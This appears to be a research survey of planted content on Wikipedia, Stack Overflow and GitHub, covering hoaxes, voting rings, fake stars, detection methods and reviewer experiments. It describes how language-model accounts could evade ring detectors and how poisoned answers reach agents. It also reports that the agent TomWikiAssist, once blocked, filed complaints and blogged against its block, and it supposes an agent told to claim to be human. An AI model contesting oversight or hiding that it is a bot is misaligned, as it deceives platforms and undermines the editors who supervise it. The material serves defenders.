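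Experienced volunteers check new articles in a process called patrol, either passing each page or flagging a problem. They reached 80% of new articles within an hour of creation and 95% within a day. Editors flagged 90% of hoaxes within an hour of patrol and 92% within a day, but about 1% went unflagged for more than a year.

A hoax that survived the first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. Obvious hoaxes disappear first, so those that remain are better made or have attracted less attention, and they don't get a second patrol. Zhemao's fabrications on Chinese Wikipedia, some of which lasted for years, fit this pattern.

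Most hoaxes that lasted at least a week had few readers. Their median was three views a day, and only 1% had 100 or more. Hoaxes with more daily readers tended to be removed sooner, as expected if readers report what they notice, but the relationship was weak. Long-lived hoaxes still collected more views in total, and 24 of them had more than 10,000 each.

Kumar and colleagues compared 301 successful hoaxes, which had lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day, with failed hoaxes and genuine articles. Successful hoaxes were longer than genuine articles, with a median of 134 words against 71, and had almost as many links to other Wikipedia pages. The median failed hoax had no such links.

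Some hoaxers seem to have planted mentions of their hoax elsewhere on Wikipedia before creating the article. For 24% of successful hoaxes, the first mention elsewhere appeared less than an hour before the article, compared with under 5% of genuine articles. People without accounts added 45% of these first mentions, compared with 19% for genuine articles. The researchers suspect that many of these people were the hoaxers, but couldn't confirm it. The equivalent on an answer site would be using a second account to recommend a package just before posting an answer about it.

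Hoaxes differed from genuine articles more clearly in their authors' histories than in the articles themselves. Accounts less than an hour old created about 3% of genuine articles, a quarter of successful hoaxes and 60% of failed ones. A program could distinguish long-lived hoaxes from genuine articles with 92% accuracy by using the article's appearance and links, earlier mentions of its subject, and its author's history. It also found a hoax about a popcorn entrepreneur that had been on Wikipedia for almost seven years.

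That accuracy comes from a test with equal numbers of hoaxes and genuine articles. On a site where one article in a thousand was a hoax, a program that was right 92% of the time about both kinds would wrongly flag nearly 90 genuine articles for every hoax it caught. Editors could use its output as a list of pages to check, but couldn't safely delete everything on it.

People did much worse when they could see only the page. The researchers showed paid participants one hoax and one genuine article of similar appearance and asked them to pick the hoax without searching the web. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to suspect the article that was shorter or had fewer links, but a hoaxer can easily add text and links. The program scored 86% on the same pairs, but only 47% when the researchers restricted it to appearance.

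### Holding edits for review

Patrol happens after an article is online, but Wikipedia can also hold changes back for review. On English Wikipedia, administrators can apply "pending changes" to selected pages, which hides edits by new or unregistered users from most readers until a reviewer accepts them. Since 2008, German Wikipedia has used a broader version called flagged revisions, which covers articles in general and shows readers the last approved version by default.

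Holding newcomers' edits for review delays their corrections, which wait in the same queue as vandalism. The queue grows whenever edits arrive faster than volunteers can read them. A newcomer who fixes a mistake and sees nothing change may not fix another.

Flagged revisions appear to drive away fewer contributors than critics feared. Tran, Champion and colleagues studied 17 language editions of Wikipedia, some of which had adopted the system, in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022). They found that it was very effective at keeping poor edits out of public view. They also found some evidence that it discouraged people without accounts from contributing, but its effects on the overall amount and quality of contributions were moderate at most.

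Poor edits, however, are mostly the kind that a reviewer can recognise. Hoaxes are harder to spot, and data on them give a rough idea of how often reviewers miss such cases. Kumar and colleagues compared 12,901 hoaxes that patrollers had flagged with 2,692 that they had let through. Patrollers therefore missed about 17% of these hoaxes, and the true rate must be higher because the data can't include hoaxes that nobody has found. Reviewers who read edits before publication would face the same problem if they did the same quick check. On Stack Overflow, for example, a reviewer may see that the code still looks tidy and approve a suggested edit that changes one encryption setting.

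### Wikipedia's rules on AI-written text

Volunteers need time to review submissions, and a language model can produce a plausible article much faster than a person can check its references. In March 2026, English Wikipedia responded by banning the use of language models to write or rewrite articles. The two exemptions, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned*, let editors ask a model to suggest corrections to their own writing, provided that it adds no text of its own, and use one to help with translation.

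The best-known case of an AI agent editing Wikipedia began in the first week of March, just before the rule came in, when an account called TomWikiAssist started editing. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) identifies its operator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, and reports that the agent researched and wrote the articles autonomously. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that the articles' subjects included Constitutional AI and scalable oversight, two approaches to supervising AI systems.

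After the account had published several articles, a volunteer called SecretSpectre became suspicious and asked about it. The agent replied that it was an AI. Another editor then blocked the account under an existing rule against unregistered bots, according to the news site ForkLog. Gizmodo describes a long discussion among editors on the account's talk page about what to do. The agent also filed a conduct complaint against human editors, as The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts, and published blog posts criticising the block. In one, it defended its edits by saying that they cited verifiable sources.

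The news reports don't describe the articles as deliberate hoaxes. Editors could block the bot for running without approval, without having to prove that anything it wrote was false. This is a sensible way to save reviewers' time, but it depends on knowing that a bot is responsible. TomWikiAssist had "Assist" in its name and said it was a bot when a volunteer asked. Someone using an agent to plant false material could give it a more ordinary name and instruct it to claim to be human.

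## Bought and coordinated votes

Most insecure answers on Stack Overflow probably received genuine votes. An adversary who can't wait for genuine votes can recruit friends, open extra accounts or pay for votes. Researchers struggle to measure this because Stack Overflow doesn't publish who voted for what. They have to infer from public records which votes were arranged, and they can rarely confirm it.

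### Voting rings and bounty gaming

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues began by looking for ways of cheating that users had already described on Stack Exchange's meta sites, which are forums where users debate the rules and complain about abuse. In March 2018 they searched two of these forums for "voting ring", found 8,551 posts and read a random sample of 1,697. Only 74 of the sampled posts described a way of cheating.

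The 2021 preprint lists six types of scheme, while the peer-reviewed version by Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2024), *Reputation Gaming in Crowd Technical Knowledge Sharing*, lists four. The four are probably voting rings, bounty gaming, badge hunting and edit gaming, which raise the cheat's own reputation and which the preprint already treated separately from the other two. Those two lower someone else's standing. In revenge voting, users downvote a person they have quarrelled with, and in a closing ring, they work together to get someone's questions closed. One contributor was sure that closing rings existed but didn't know whether they were malicious.

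In the simplest voting ring, one member asks a question, the others answer it, and everyone upvotes everyone else. Members may also upvote each other's posts across many pages, which is harder to notice from any single page. One complaint describes many students from a single university who opened dozens of accounts, posted terrible questions, answered them with mostly plagiarised text and voted for these posts. Another describes new accounts that posted off-topic questions, answered them and accepted each other's answers within five minutes, before volunteers could close the questions. The acceptances gave the accounts enough points to start upvoting, so the ring needed no approval from outsiders.

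Users can also abuse bounties. An asker can award the bounty to a friend instead of to the best answer, as in the complaint about the near copy. Or a ring member can place a bounty on a question and have the others upvote it, so that the votes appear to come from people the bounty attracted. Six upvotes at 10 points each earn 60 points, which more than makes up for a 50-point bounty.

In the case most relevant to planted entries, a user with a high reputation placed bounties on three questions to reward answers that a friend had already written. The friend needed the points to gain moderation privileges. A user needs 2,000 points to edit other people's posts without review, so one well-regarded account can give another account that power with four 500-point bounties, even if the recipient has shown no skill.

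Badge hunters target awards such as Reversal, which Stack Overflow gives for a highly rated answer to a question with a score of −5 or lower. A ring can earn it by downvoting its own question and upvoting its own answer. Edit gaming consists of making many trivial edits for 2 points each.

The preprint calls voting rings the most prevalent fraud because users discussed them most, but the researchers had searched for the phrase "voting ring", so that result was to be expected. The complaints mostly concern points. One moderator wrote that a ring had been "propping up low-quality or incorrect content", but none of the cases quoted in the preprint involves malicious code.

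### Finding a ring without seeing the votes

The researchers' first detection method starts with pairs of users who have each answered at least one of the other's questions. The September 2018 data contained 21,072 such users. Each user is a point in a graph, and each answer is an arrow from the asker to the person who answered, labeled with how long the answer took and whether the asker accepted it.

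A program then divides the graph into groups whose members deal mostly with each other. It looks for the division with the highest modularity, which can be written as

*Q* = Σ [ *L*/*m* − (*D*/2*m*)² ]

The sum runs over the groups. The whole graph contains *m* answers, of which *L* are exchanged inside a given group. Each answer has two ends, one at the asker and one at the answerer, and *D* is the number of ends that belong to the group's members. The first term is the share of all answers that stay inside the group, and the second is the share expected if the same people had paired up at random.

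Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara have exchanged eight answers among themselves, Dev and Elif have exchanged four, and the two sets of friends have never dealt with each other. Then

*Q* = [8/12 − (16/24)²] + [4/12 − (8/24)²] ≈ 0.44

Putting all five people in one group would give a *Q* of zero, so the program keeps them apart.

Most groups are harmless, so the method adds conditions. One version flags a group if it has no links to anyone outside, its members have exchanged at least eight answers, and every answer arrived within 24 hours. The rule would flag Ann, Ben and Cara if they answered that quickly, but not Dev and Elif, who have exchanged too few answers.

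If Ben and Dev then each answer one of the other's questions, the best division stays the same, but *Q* falls to about 0.32. Neither group is isolated any longer, so the rule flags nobody. The isolation condition spares ordinary users who often help each other, but it also limits the method to finding rings whose members interact only with each other.

On the real data, the speed rule flagged 37 groups containing 111 users. A second rule, with no speed requirement, flagged 29 groups that had at least ten answers, all accepted by the asker. A third rule looked for isolated groups that posted nearly the same question more than once, or nearly the same questions and answers.

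### Sudden jumps in reputation

The second method needs no graph. It compares each user's reputation in successive quarterly copies of the site's data and calculates

φ = (user's gain − average gain) / average gain

Active users gained about 15 points a quarter on average. The loosest setting flagged the 20,566 users with a φ above 28, meaning a gain of more than about 435 points. The strictest setting flagged the 1,858 users with a φ above 130, or a gain of more than about 1,965 points.

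Most users do so little that these thresholds look extreme, but an active user could reach them. A gain of 435 points takes about 44 upvotes in three months, which one good answer to a common question could bring. *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users expertise* found that 12% of the users it studied owed their entire reputation to a single answer. Even 1,965 points takes about two upvotes a day, which a keen expert could easily get.

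### Checking the methods against Stack Overflow's removals

To test both methods, the researchers searched the public reputation histories of flagged users for points that Stack Overflow had taken away. The site labels a loss "User was removed" when someone who had voted for the user no longer has an account. It uses "Voting corrected" when it has cancelled votes because one person voted on many of the user's posts in a short time.

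Around 60–80% of flagged users had lost points in this way, according to both the preprint and the version published by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues. The preprint's detailed results vary more widely.

| Rule | Users checked | Had lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated group, at least 8 answers, all within 24 hours | 111 | 73% |
| Isolated group, at least 10 answers, all accepted | 64 | 69% |
| Isolated group, near-identical questions | 81 | 41% |
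| Isolated group, near-identical questions and answers | 16 | 62% |
| Gained more than about 435 points in a quarter | 84 | 61% |
| Gained more than about 990 points in a quarter | 87 | 86% |
| Gained more than about 1,965 points in a quarter | 91 | 87% |

This test is imperfect because it measures how often the researchers agreed with Stack Overflow's own detection. Rings that both missed don't appear in the table. The speed rule's recall of 89% means that, in the samples checked, it picked out 89% of the users who had lost points, not 89% of all rings. The data also exclude accounts that Stack Overflow deleted outright, which probably include some of the most blatant cheats.

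Losing points doesn't prove that a user cheated. A voter may have closed their account for private reasons. The site's explanation of "voting corrected" also mentions readers who find one great answer and upvote everything else by its author, who may know nothing about the votes. In a field experiment on a large question-and-answer site, Jiang (2025) gave people anonymous upvotes they hadn't asked for.

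This matters most for the second method, because somebody who has received thousands of votes has very likely received a few from an account that later disappeared. The users this method flagged who had lost points had 19,190 points on average and had lost 147, less than 1% of their total. Those found through isolated groups had 5,501 points on average and had lost 260, nearly 5%. The 73% for quick, isolated groups is therefore better evidence of cheating than the 87% for the largest jumps.

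Even in the quick groups, Stack Overflow had often penalised only some of the members. At least one member had lost points in 30 of the 37 groups, and every member had in 20. The preprint suggests that the site may have missed the others, or may have had private information that cleared them. In 80% of those 30 groups, the first penalties came while members were still posting to each other. That is encouraging, but the figure doesn't cover rings that Stack Overflow never caught.

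All of these findings describe the site in 2018 and 2019. The rates may have changed since then. When Jallow and Bugiel repeated older studies, several of the results had changed.

### Fake stars on GitHub

GitHub hosts most of the world's open-source software, in projects called repositories. Users can star a repository to bookmark it or show appreciation, and many programmers look at star counts when they choose software. GitHub publishes who gave each star and when, so researchers can study the stars directly instead of inferring approval from conversations.

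For *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (2024), He, Kapravelos and colleagues built a program called StarScout and ran it on 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024. One of the two patterns it looks for is an account that stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day and is never active again. Honest people sometimes behave like this, so StarScout ignores the pattern unless a repository has at least 50 such stars, which is often the minimum order sellers accept.

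The second pattern, called lockstep, is a group of at least 50 accounts that repeatedly star the same repositories at about the same time. The group must have at least ten repositories in common, each starred by at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. A popular conference talk might explain one such burst of stars, but ten bursts from the same group are hard to explain innocently.

StarScout found six million suspicious stars on 26,254 repositories. Many popular projects had a few, probably because fake accounts star well-known software to look normal. The researchers kept only repositories that had at least one month with more than 50 suspicious stars making up over half of that month's stars, and where suspicious stars were more than a tenth of the all-time total. This left 18,617 repositories, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars. The 3.81 million figure, about 1% of all stars in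 the period, is the better estimate of stars arranged for promotion.

The effect on popular new repositories was much greater. In July 2024, the worst month, fake star campaigns promoted about one in six of the repositories that received at least 50 stars.

The researchers tested StarScout on a known malware network rather than buying stars, which would have funded the sellers. It found 688 of the network's 847 repositories (81%) and 76% of the accounts. Of all the repositories StarScout had identified, 90% were gone from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of ordinary repositories with at least 50 stars. As on Stack Overflow, this partly measures agreement with the platform, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be an accident.

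### What the stars promoted

He and colleagues conclude that most campaigns promoted short-lived repositories containing malware. One repository they examined had 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspicious. It looked like a blockchain application, but its code stole cryptocurrency. Someone, probably a victim, had left a warning on its discussion page.

The evidence is weaker for most repositories. GitHub's public records don't preserve the contents of deleted projects, so the researchers had to judge them by their names, which often referred to pirated software, game cheats or automatic cryptocurrency trading. Surviving repositories with similar names often led to malware. It is reasonable to infer that the deleted ones often did too, particularly as 84% of all the promoted repositories were active for less than ten days, although GitHub could have removed some of the deleted ones for breaching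 copyright.

The researchers also read a sample of the surviving repositories. Excluding those that had reached GitHub's Trending page or appeared in a package registry, 31% were spam or phishing, which here means luring people into downloading something harmful. Many of the rest were ordinary AI or blockchain projects, whose owners presumably wanted to impress investors or employers.

GitHub had removed nearly all the stars from some malicious repositories but left the repositories online. This looks like a missed opportunity, because the fake stars were a reason to inspect the code and GitHub had apparently dealt only with the stars. The researchers reported 130 phishing repositories in total, and GitHub had taken them all down by August 2025.

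Few campaigns reached a wide audience through official channels. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories appeared on the Trending page, according to an archive that covers five programming languages. Packages in public registries were linked to 229 of the repositories, and about 70% of those packages had no other package depending on them. Socket, a security company that worked with the researchers, later checked about two million lists of the components in its customers' software and found that 283 included a package with a fake star history.

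### Whether bought stars bring real attention

The researchers tracked repositories month by month to see whether fake stars attract real ones. Their statistical model allows for lasting differences between repositories, such as one being more useful than another. Other things equal, doubling a month's fake stars went with about 5% more real stars the next month, compared with about 29% more for doubling its real stars. The benefit of fake stars shrank in the second month, and after that a larger accumulated total of fake stars went with slightly fewer new real stars.

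The researchers present this as a warning to honest developers that buying stars doesn't help, which is probably true for them. It would not discourage somebody distributing malware, whose repository will be gone within ten days anyway. The model also counts new stars rather than victims, and a person can download and run a program without starring it. Nor does the model establish cause, since owners who are bad at attracting users may be more likely to buy stars.

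Stars may matter less for the skills that AI agents use. Seddik (2026), in *Skill Constellations*, traced 2.2 million cases in which a GitHub repository acquired an agent skill, and found that a repository's star count had almost no relation to how often others copied from it. Seddik estimated that a reviewer who checked the 100 repositories with the most stars in advance would have prevented 0.5% of later adoptions of high-risk skills. Checking 100 repositories chosen by a model that relied heavily on past copying would have prevented 14.9%. "High-risk" describes what a skill can do, and most such skills may be benign.

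This suggests that buying GitHub stars for a skill will not necessarily get it copied. The finding doesn't apply to sites that sort entries by popularity, as ClawHub did when faked downloads pushed a planted skill to the top of its category.

### What approval costs

Sellers advertise stars openly. In July 2024, He and colleagues collected seven sellers' prices, which ranged from $0.10 to $1.62 per star, with minimum orders of 20 to 100 stars. Some sellers promised immediate delivery or delivery within hours, while the most expensive quoted 7 to 30 days. At those prices, the 109 suspicious stars on the fake blockchain application would have cost between $11 and $177, which the theft from a single wallet could cover.

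Some users join exchanges, a form of voting ring, where they star each other's projects instead of paying cash. Some companies have offered gifts in return for stars. The researchers count all of these stars as fake.

Any new GitHub account can give a star, but upvoting on Stack Overflow has traditionally required 15 reputation points, so a seller of upvotes has to prepare each account first. However, a buyer needs far fewer upvotes than stars. Scores in the 2017 Android study averaged below 5, so ten extra votes would lift an answer to the top of many pages. If upvotes cost the same as stars, ten would cost between $1 and $16. The real price may well be higher, but it would have to be much higher to deter a thief.

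### Accounts run by language models

A language model can now write the posts that make a fake account look like a person. The Stack Overflow data are too old to show the effect of this. The GitHub data run to the end of 2024, but the researchers didn't try to identify which accounts used a model. Predicting how well each detection cue will keep working is therefore a matter of judgement.

Writing style looks like the weakest sign of a voting ring. Near-identical questions were already the poorest sign in 2018, and a model can now word every post differently. Text that sounds machine-written isn't reliable evidence either, because many honest users have a model draft their answers. Automated review of the text may not help much. A study by He and colleagues used o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to sort repositories by their descriptions. The model usually agreed with the human reviewer, but it could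 miss a well-disguised phishing repository if the description looked legitimate.

Fast replies are similarly becoming weaker evidence of a prior arrangement, because anyone can now get a draft answer from a model in under a minute. In 2018, a group whose members always answered each other within a day stood out.

The timing of votes should be harder to disguise than the accounts that cast them, because a seller who promises 100 stars this week has to deliver them this week, however human the accounts appear. He et al. make this argument for StarScout, and it applies to any attacker in a hurry. But an attacker as patient as Jia Tan, who was behind the XZ Utils attack, could spread the same votes over a year.

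Rules that flag isolated groups will probably become less effective, because a model can keep up friendly exchanges with strangers with almost no effort from the seller. Lockstep detection is harder to evade because it flags accounts that repeatedly act together, even if they also deal with outsiders. A seller who reuses accounts for many customers can hardly avoid that pattern. Discarding each account after one job would break it, but would produce the one-day accounts that StarScout also checks for. To evade both checks, a seller would have to give every account a long and varied history before using it for a single job, which used to take a lot of work.

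Some fake accounts already had such a history. About 78% of those in GitHub campaigns did almost nothing except give stars, but another 15% also created repositories and uploaded code. The researchers checked some of these more active accounts by hand and couldn't always tell whether they were real. Cheap language models could make such accounts much more common.

The platforms themselves have better evidence, such as the network addresses from which accounts connect. He and colleagues say that public patterns alone don't justify punishing anyone, and that a platform would usually need private records like these. Using a model to write convincing posts doesn't hide a shared address. But many honest AI agents run in the same few data centres, so a shared address may be weaker evidence on a site built for agents than on one built for people.

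Agents could also set off false alarms by acting alike without coordinating. If a software update breaks thousands of programs on the same morning, agents built on the same model may all search for the error, find the same answer and confirm it within the hour. After a few such mornings, the agents would look very much like a voting ring to a program that checks for accounts acting in lockstep.

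## Experiments with people who vote, copy and review

The GitHub records can't show whether fake approval causes genuine approval. Experimenters can test this by casting fake votes on randomly chosen posts and watching what other users do. Researchers have also run experiments on programmers' decisions to copy code and reviewers' decisions to approve it, which come later and help a planted entry succeed.

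### Whether one early vote attracts others

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, ran their experiment on a social news site that resembles Reddit. Over five months, they randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments a single fake vote. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments got an upvote, 1,942 got a downvote and 95,290 got no fake vote. Because the assignment was random, any later difference between the groups had to come from the fake vote and not from the quality of the comments.

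The next person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, according to MIT News. This increase is relative, so if five viewers in a hundred would normally upvote a comment, the fake vote would raise that to between six and seven. The effect accumulated, and other users' ratings of these comments ended up 25% higher on average.

Fake downvotes had no lasting effect on average. They attracted some further downvotes, but also upvotes from readers who seemed to think the comment had been treated unfairly, and the two reactions cancelled out (Taylor, 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*). Readers made no similar effort to undo the fake upvotes.

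A fake upvote could work by drawing more voters who tend to upvote anyway, or by changing what voters think. Taylor and his co-authors followed the same users over time and found little sign that the fake votes drew a different type of voter. But users gave a larger share of upvotes after seeing a fake upvote, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

The herding, which could help someone plant an answer, depended on the topic. It appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under IT, the site's closest topic to programming. Readers may rely less on other people's votes when they can test a claim themselves, or there may have been too few IT comments to detect an effect.

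*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reported rather different results on Reddit. Between September 2013 and January 2014, a program cast random votes on new posts and comments, then recorded their scores four days later, subtracting its own vote. The sample contained 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, and roughly a third of each received no vote from the program, for comparison.

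An upvote raised the final scores of posts by 11% on average but did not clearly raise those of comments. A downvote lowered the final scores of posts by 5% and those of comments by 37%. These averages are uncertain because a few Reddit posts have extremely high scores, but the downvote result clearly contradicts the earlier experiment.

The disagreement matters to both attackers and defenders. An adversary can push a correct answer below the planted one with a few downvotes if other readers don't offset them. If readers do tend to offset downvotes, a security expert who downvotes a dangerous answer may prompt a sympathetic upvote from somebody for whom the code worked.

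### How many fake votes an attacker needs

Suppose a planted answer would earn *F* genuine votes without any help, and the top answer on the page has a score of *R*. If the first fake upvote raises the planted answer's genuine votes by a proportion *h*, the number of fake votes *v* needed to overtake the top answer is given by

*v* > *R* − (1 + *h*)*F*

On a quiet page with *F* = 4 and *R* = 9, the attacker needs six fake votes without herding and five with the 25% increase from the first experiment. On a busy page with *F* = 40 and *R* = 45, the attacker again needs six without herding, but one early fake vote is enough if it brings in ten more genuine votes. Even the 11% increase that Glenski and Weninger measured for Reddit posts would make one fake vote enough.

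Herding therefore helps the attacker very little on most programming pages, where scores are low. It could help a lot on a popular page with two closely matched answers. The lack of an effect on IT topics is little reassurance for a platform, though, because six votes are not many to buy.

The formula assumes that only the first fake vote attracts others, because the experimenters never gave an item more than one fake vote. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), which also reports on random votes for Reddit posts, predicts that several fake votes would have a larger effect, but this is a guess. The paper found that an immediate upvote worked slightly better than a delayed one.

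Other differences between Stack Overflow and the two sites could raise or lower *h*. Stack Overflow lists answers by score, so a fake vote can move an answer up the page as well as change the number beside it. Reddit also ranks by score, but Glenski and Weninger describe the site in the first experiment as ordering comments only by time. Votes on a news comment mostly arrive within days, while a programming answer can collect them for years, so the effect of one early vote has more time to fade.

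### Copying code that works

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) tested whether programmers write less secure code when they rely on Stack Overflow. They gave four tasks to each of 54 people with Android programming experience, most of them students, and allowed 20 to 30 minutes per task. One task was to store a user's password on the phone. Another was to connect to a server whose certificate had the wrong name, where the tempting shortcut is to accept any certificate.

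The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group could use only Stack Overflow, another only Android's official documentation, and a third only two programming books, while the fourth could use anything. Every source contained a secure solution to every task. The researchers did not ask for secure code in the instructions.

Participants with Stack Overflow produced working code for 67% of the tasks, about the same as those with books (66%) and far more than those with the official documentation (40%). The researchers then checked the working solutions for security.

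| Source allowed | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 (51%) | 17 |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 (66%) | 10 |
| Books | 37 | 27 (73%) | 10 |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 (86%) | 3 |

The Stack Overflow and official documentation groups were about the same size, and each produced 18 secure solutions. Stack Overflow had the lowest percentage of secure solutions, and the documentation had the highest, because Stack Overflow helped people finish tasks they might otherwise have abandoned, and many of the extra solutions were insecure. An attacker who plants an answer would benefit from the same situation, in which someone is stuck, short of time and willing to accept any code that runs.

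The book group did best overall, with as many working solutions as the Stack Overflow group and more secure ones. But only one person in the free-choice group opened a book. The others spent much of their time in the official documentation, but often pasted a snippet from Stack Overflow as the deadline approached.

The 14 professional programmers wrote working code for a median of three of the four tasks, compared with two for everyone else, but the median share of secure solutions was 67% in both groups. The comparison is rough because there were so few professionals, but it doesn't suggest that employing experienced people solves the problem.

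Some participants knew they were using insecure code. One said of a snippet, "I know this is a very bad idea", and used it anyway. The share of insecure code may be higher than it would be at work, because no customers would be harmed by code written in a laboratory. More often, participants didn't think about security. They were asked to think aloud, and on 79% of the tasks they never mentioned it. Only four of the 54 used the word "secure" or "security" in a search.

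Every participant in the free-choice group began each task with a Google search, so Google's ranking also affects what people copy. Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) found that insecure examples of encryption code from Stack Overflow reached Google's top results and attracted more clicks than secure ones. An adversary whose answer ranks well on Google might not need it to rank above the other answers on its Stack Overflow page.

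### Warnings at the moment of copying

Code from insecure answers still ended up in many Android apps when the comments included a warning, but comments are easy to miss. In *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful! Deep Learning Security Nudges Towards Stronger Cryptography*, Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019) tried more prominent warnings. They trained a program to recognise insecure encryption code and built it into a modified version of Stack Overflow. When the program detected an insecure snippet, the site displayed a warning with links to safer examples, then a reminder if the user copied the snippet anyway.

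In a laboratory test, 16 people used the modified site and 11 used one without the warnings. Nearly all were students. They had an hour for five small programming tasks, and nobody told them that the experiment was about security.

The warnings had no measurable effect on whether people's code worked. This result is useful because programmers would soon resent a warning that stopped them finishing their work.

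The group with warnings wrote significantly more secure code overall, but the benefit came mainly from two tasks. When participants had to create an encryption key, 85% of solutions were secure with warnings and 40% without. When they had to make a program accept only a specific server's certificate, the figures were 77% and 33%. Most people in both groups chose a secure encryption method, so the warnings could make little difference there. On the remaining two tasks, fewer than half the solutions were secure even with warnings, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

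Both groups copied about the same ratio of insecure to secure snippets, but people who had seen the warnings tended to discard the insecure code instead of pasting it into their solution. Fischer and colleagues attribute this to the reminder that appeared when people copied code. That seems likely, but they switched on all the features together, so they can't separate its effect from that of the others. The links to safer examples probably contributed least, since people clicked them only 22 times in the whole experiment.

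One task asked participants to choose a secure version of TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. Every insecure solution in the group with warnings came from a snippet that the site had clearly marked as insecure, a failure that is hard to explain.

A warning system like this also has to detect the flaw, and this one was trained only on encryption code. The researchers point out that an adversary could design harmful code to pass the system's check. Readers would then see a recommendation beside the planted answer.

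### What reviewers find when nobody mentions security

A reviewer has more time than someone rushing to fix an error, and is supposed to look for problems. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested how much this helps. They asked 150 people, most of them professional software engineers, to review 160 lines of code that let users register for a website. The participants could assume that the code ran and passed its tests, as a well-made planted entry would also do.

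The researchers had hidden two flaws in the code. If a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group received no special instructions, and another was told that the researchers were interested in security. The other two groups were told the same and also had to complete a security checklist. One group's checklist had 22 general questions, and the other's had seven chosen to suit this code.

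| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a long checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a short checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues report that reviewers who were told to focus on security were eight times more likely to find a flaw. That figure compares odds (flaws found divided by flaws missed), not probabilities. Counting both flaws together, reviewers without instructions found 8 out of 66 (12%), while the other three groups found 127 out of 234 (54%), which made those groups about four and a half times as likely to find a given flaw.

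The researchers detected no added benefit from the checklists, which is a concern for platforms such as cq that give their reviewers one. However, with only about 40 people in each group, they could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points. Checklists may also be more useful to reviewers who would otherwise forget about security, but everyone who received a checklist in this study had already been reminded about it.

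Reviewers' explanations suggest why the instruction worked and why it didn't work better. Many who weren't given it said they had been concentrating on other things, such as the structure of the code. Those who were given it but still missed MD5 mostly said they didn't know enough to recognise the problem. One person who had a checklist thought MD5 was a good choice.

Adding reviewers should help, but perhaps less than it seems. If each reviewer with the plain security instruction has a 61% chance of noticing MD5, and their chances are independent, the probability that three of them all miss it is

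(1 − 0.61)³ ≈ 0.06

Without the instruction, the corresponding probability is about 0.49 for MD5 and 0.91 for the logged password. The true figures are probably worse, because reviewers' mistakes aren't independent. People who learned programming from the same sources tend to have the same gaps. Some reviewers also leave the job to others, and three participants said finding such a flaw wasn't their responsibility.

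These rates may be higher than ordinary reviewers would achieve. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 left before the end, and those who stayed were probably more conscientious. Every participant also reviewed code that contained flaws. A volunteer who has approved 200 harmless entries in a row may read the next one less carefully, but each participant did only one review, so the experiment could not measure this. It also did not measure how often reviewers looking for security problems objected to safe code. On a busy platform, those false alarms would leave less time for reviewing planted entries.

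### Approving an agent's draft with one click

Suppose an agent fixes an error in its user's program with a planted answer that contains a hidden weakness. The agent then drafts an entry about the fix for an agent answer platform, and the draft repeats the weakness. The user sees a preview and a button marked "Approve". If the user clicks it, the weakness will appear on another platform with a person's approval attached.

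None of the experiments above tested this decision, but the reviewers without special instructions were in the most similar position. They also saw code that appeared to work, and nobody reminded them about security. People giving a one-click approval would probably have lower detection rates than these reviewers' 3% and 21%, since the reviewers had agreed to review the code and had to write comments. Reviewers who spent longer on the task were significantly more likely to notice the logged password, and those interrupted for longer were less likely to. A person who wants to return to their own work will spend only a few seconds on the preview.

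The user has some advantages over the reviewers. A ten-line draft is easier to read than 160 lines of unfamiliar code, and the user knows the project. They may also have watched the fix run, although that won't reveal a hidden weakness.

Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output, could make matters worse. People may accept a wrong suggestion, or fail to check something because the machine seems to have dealt with it. One participant in the review experiment assumed that there would be a separate security assessment. A reviewer could just as naturally assume that an agent had checked its own code, particularly if the draft is neatly written and confidently explained.

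The experiment with warnings on Stack Overflow accidentally provides some evidence about automation bias. One task was to create an initialisation vector, a random value that helps stop encrypted messages from revealing patterns. The program wrongly recommended some insecure examples, and four of the seven insecure solutions from the group with warnings reused code from them. Those four people may have trusted the recommendation, or they may have chosen the same code without it. We can't tell which, because nobody else saw the same examples without the recommendation. To measure automation bias properly, researchers would need to show the same flawed draft to two groups, tell one that an agent wrote it and the other that a colleague did, and count how many people in each group approved it.

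The participants who ignored a clear warning about TLS show that people don't always defer to a machine. They seem to have mainly wanted to finish the task. An "Approve" button offers reviewers with the same wish an easy way to finish, because clicking it dismisses the preview, while rejecting the draft may mean explaining what is wrong.

A platform could replace the general request for approval with a specific question, such as whether the draft turns off a security check. The review experiment suggests that this would help users who know about security but aren't thinking about it. It would help less with users who don't know what the check is for. The effect might also fade after users had answered the question many times.

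## Experiments with AI agents that read planted content

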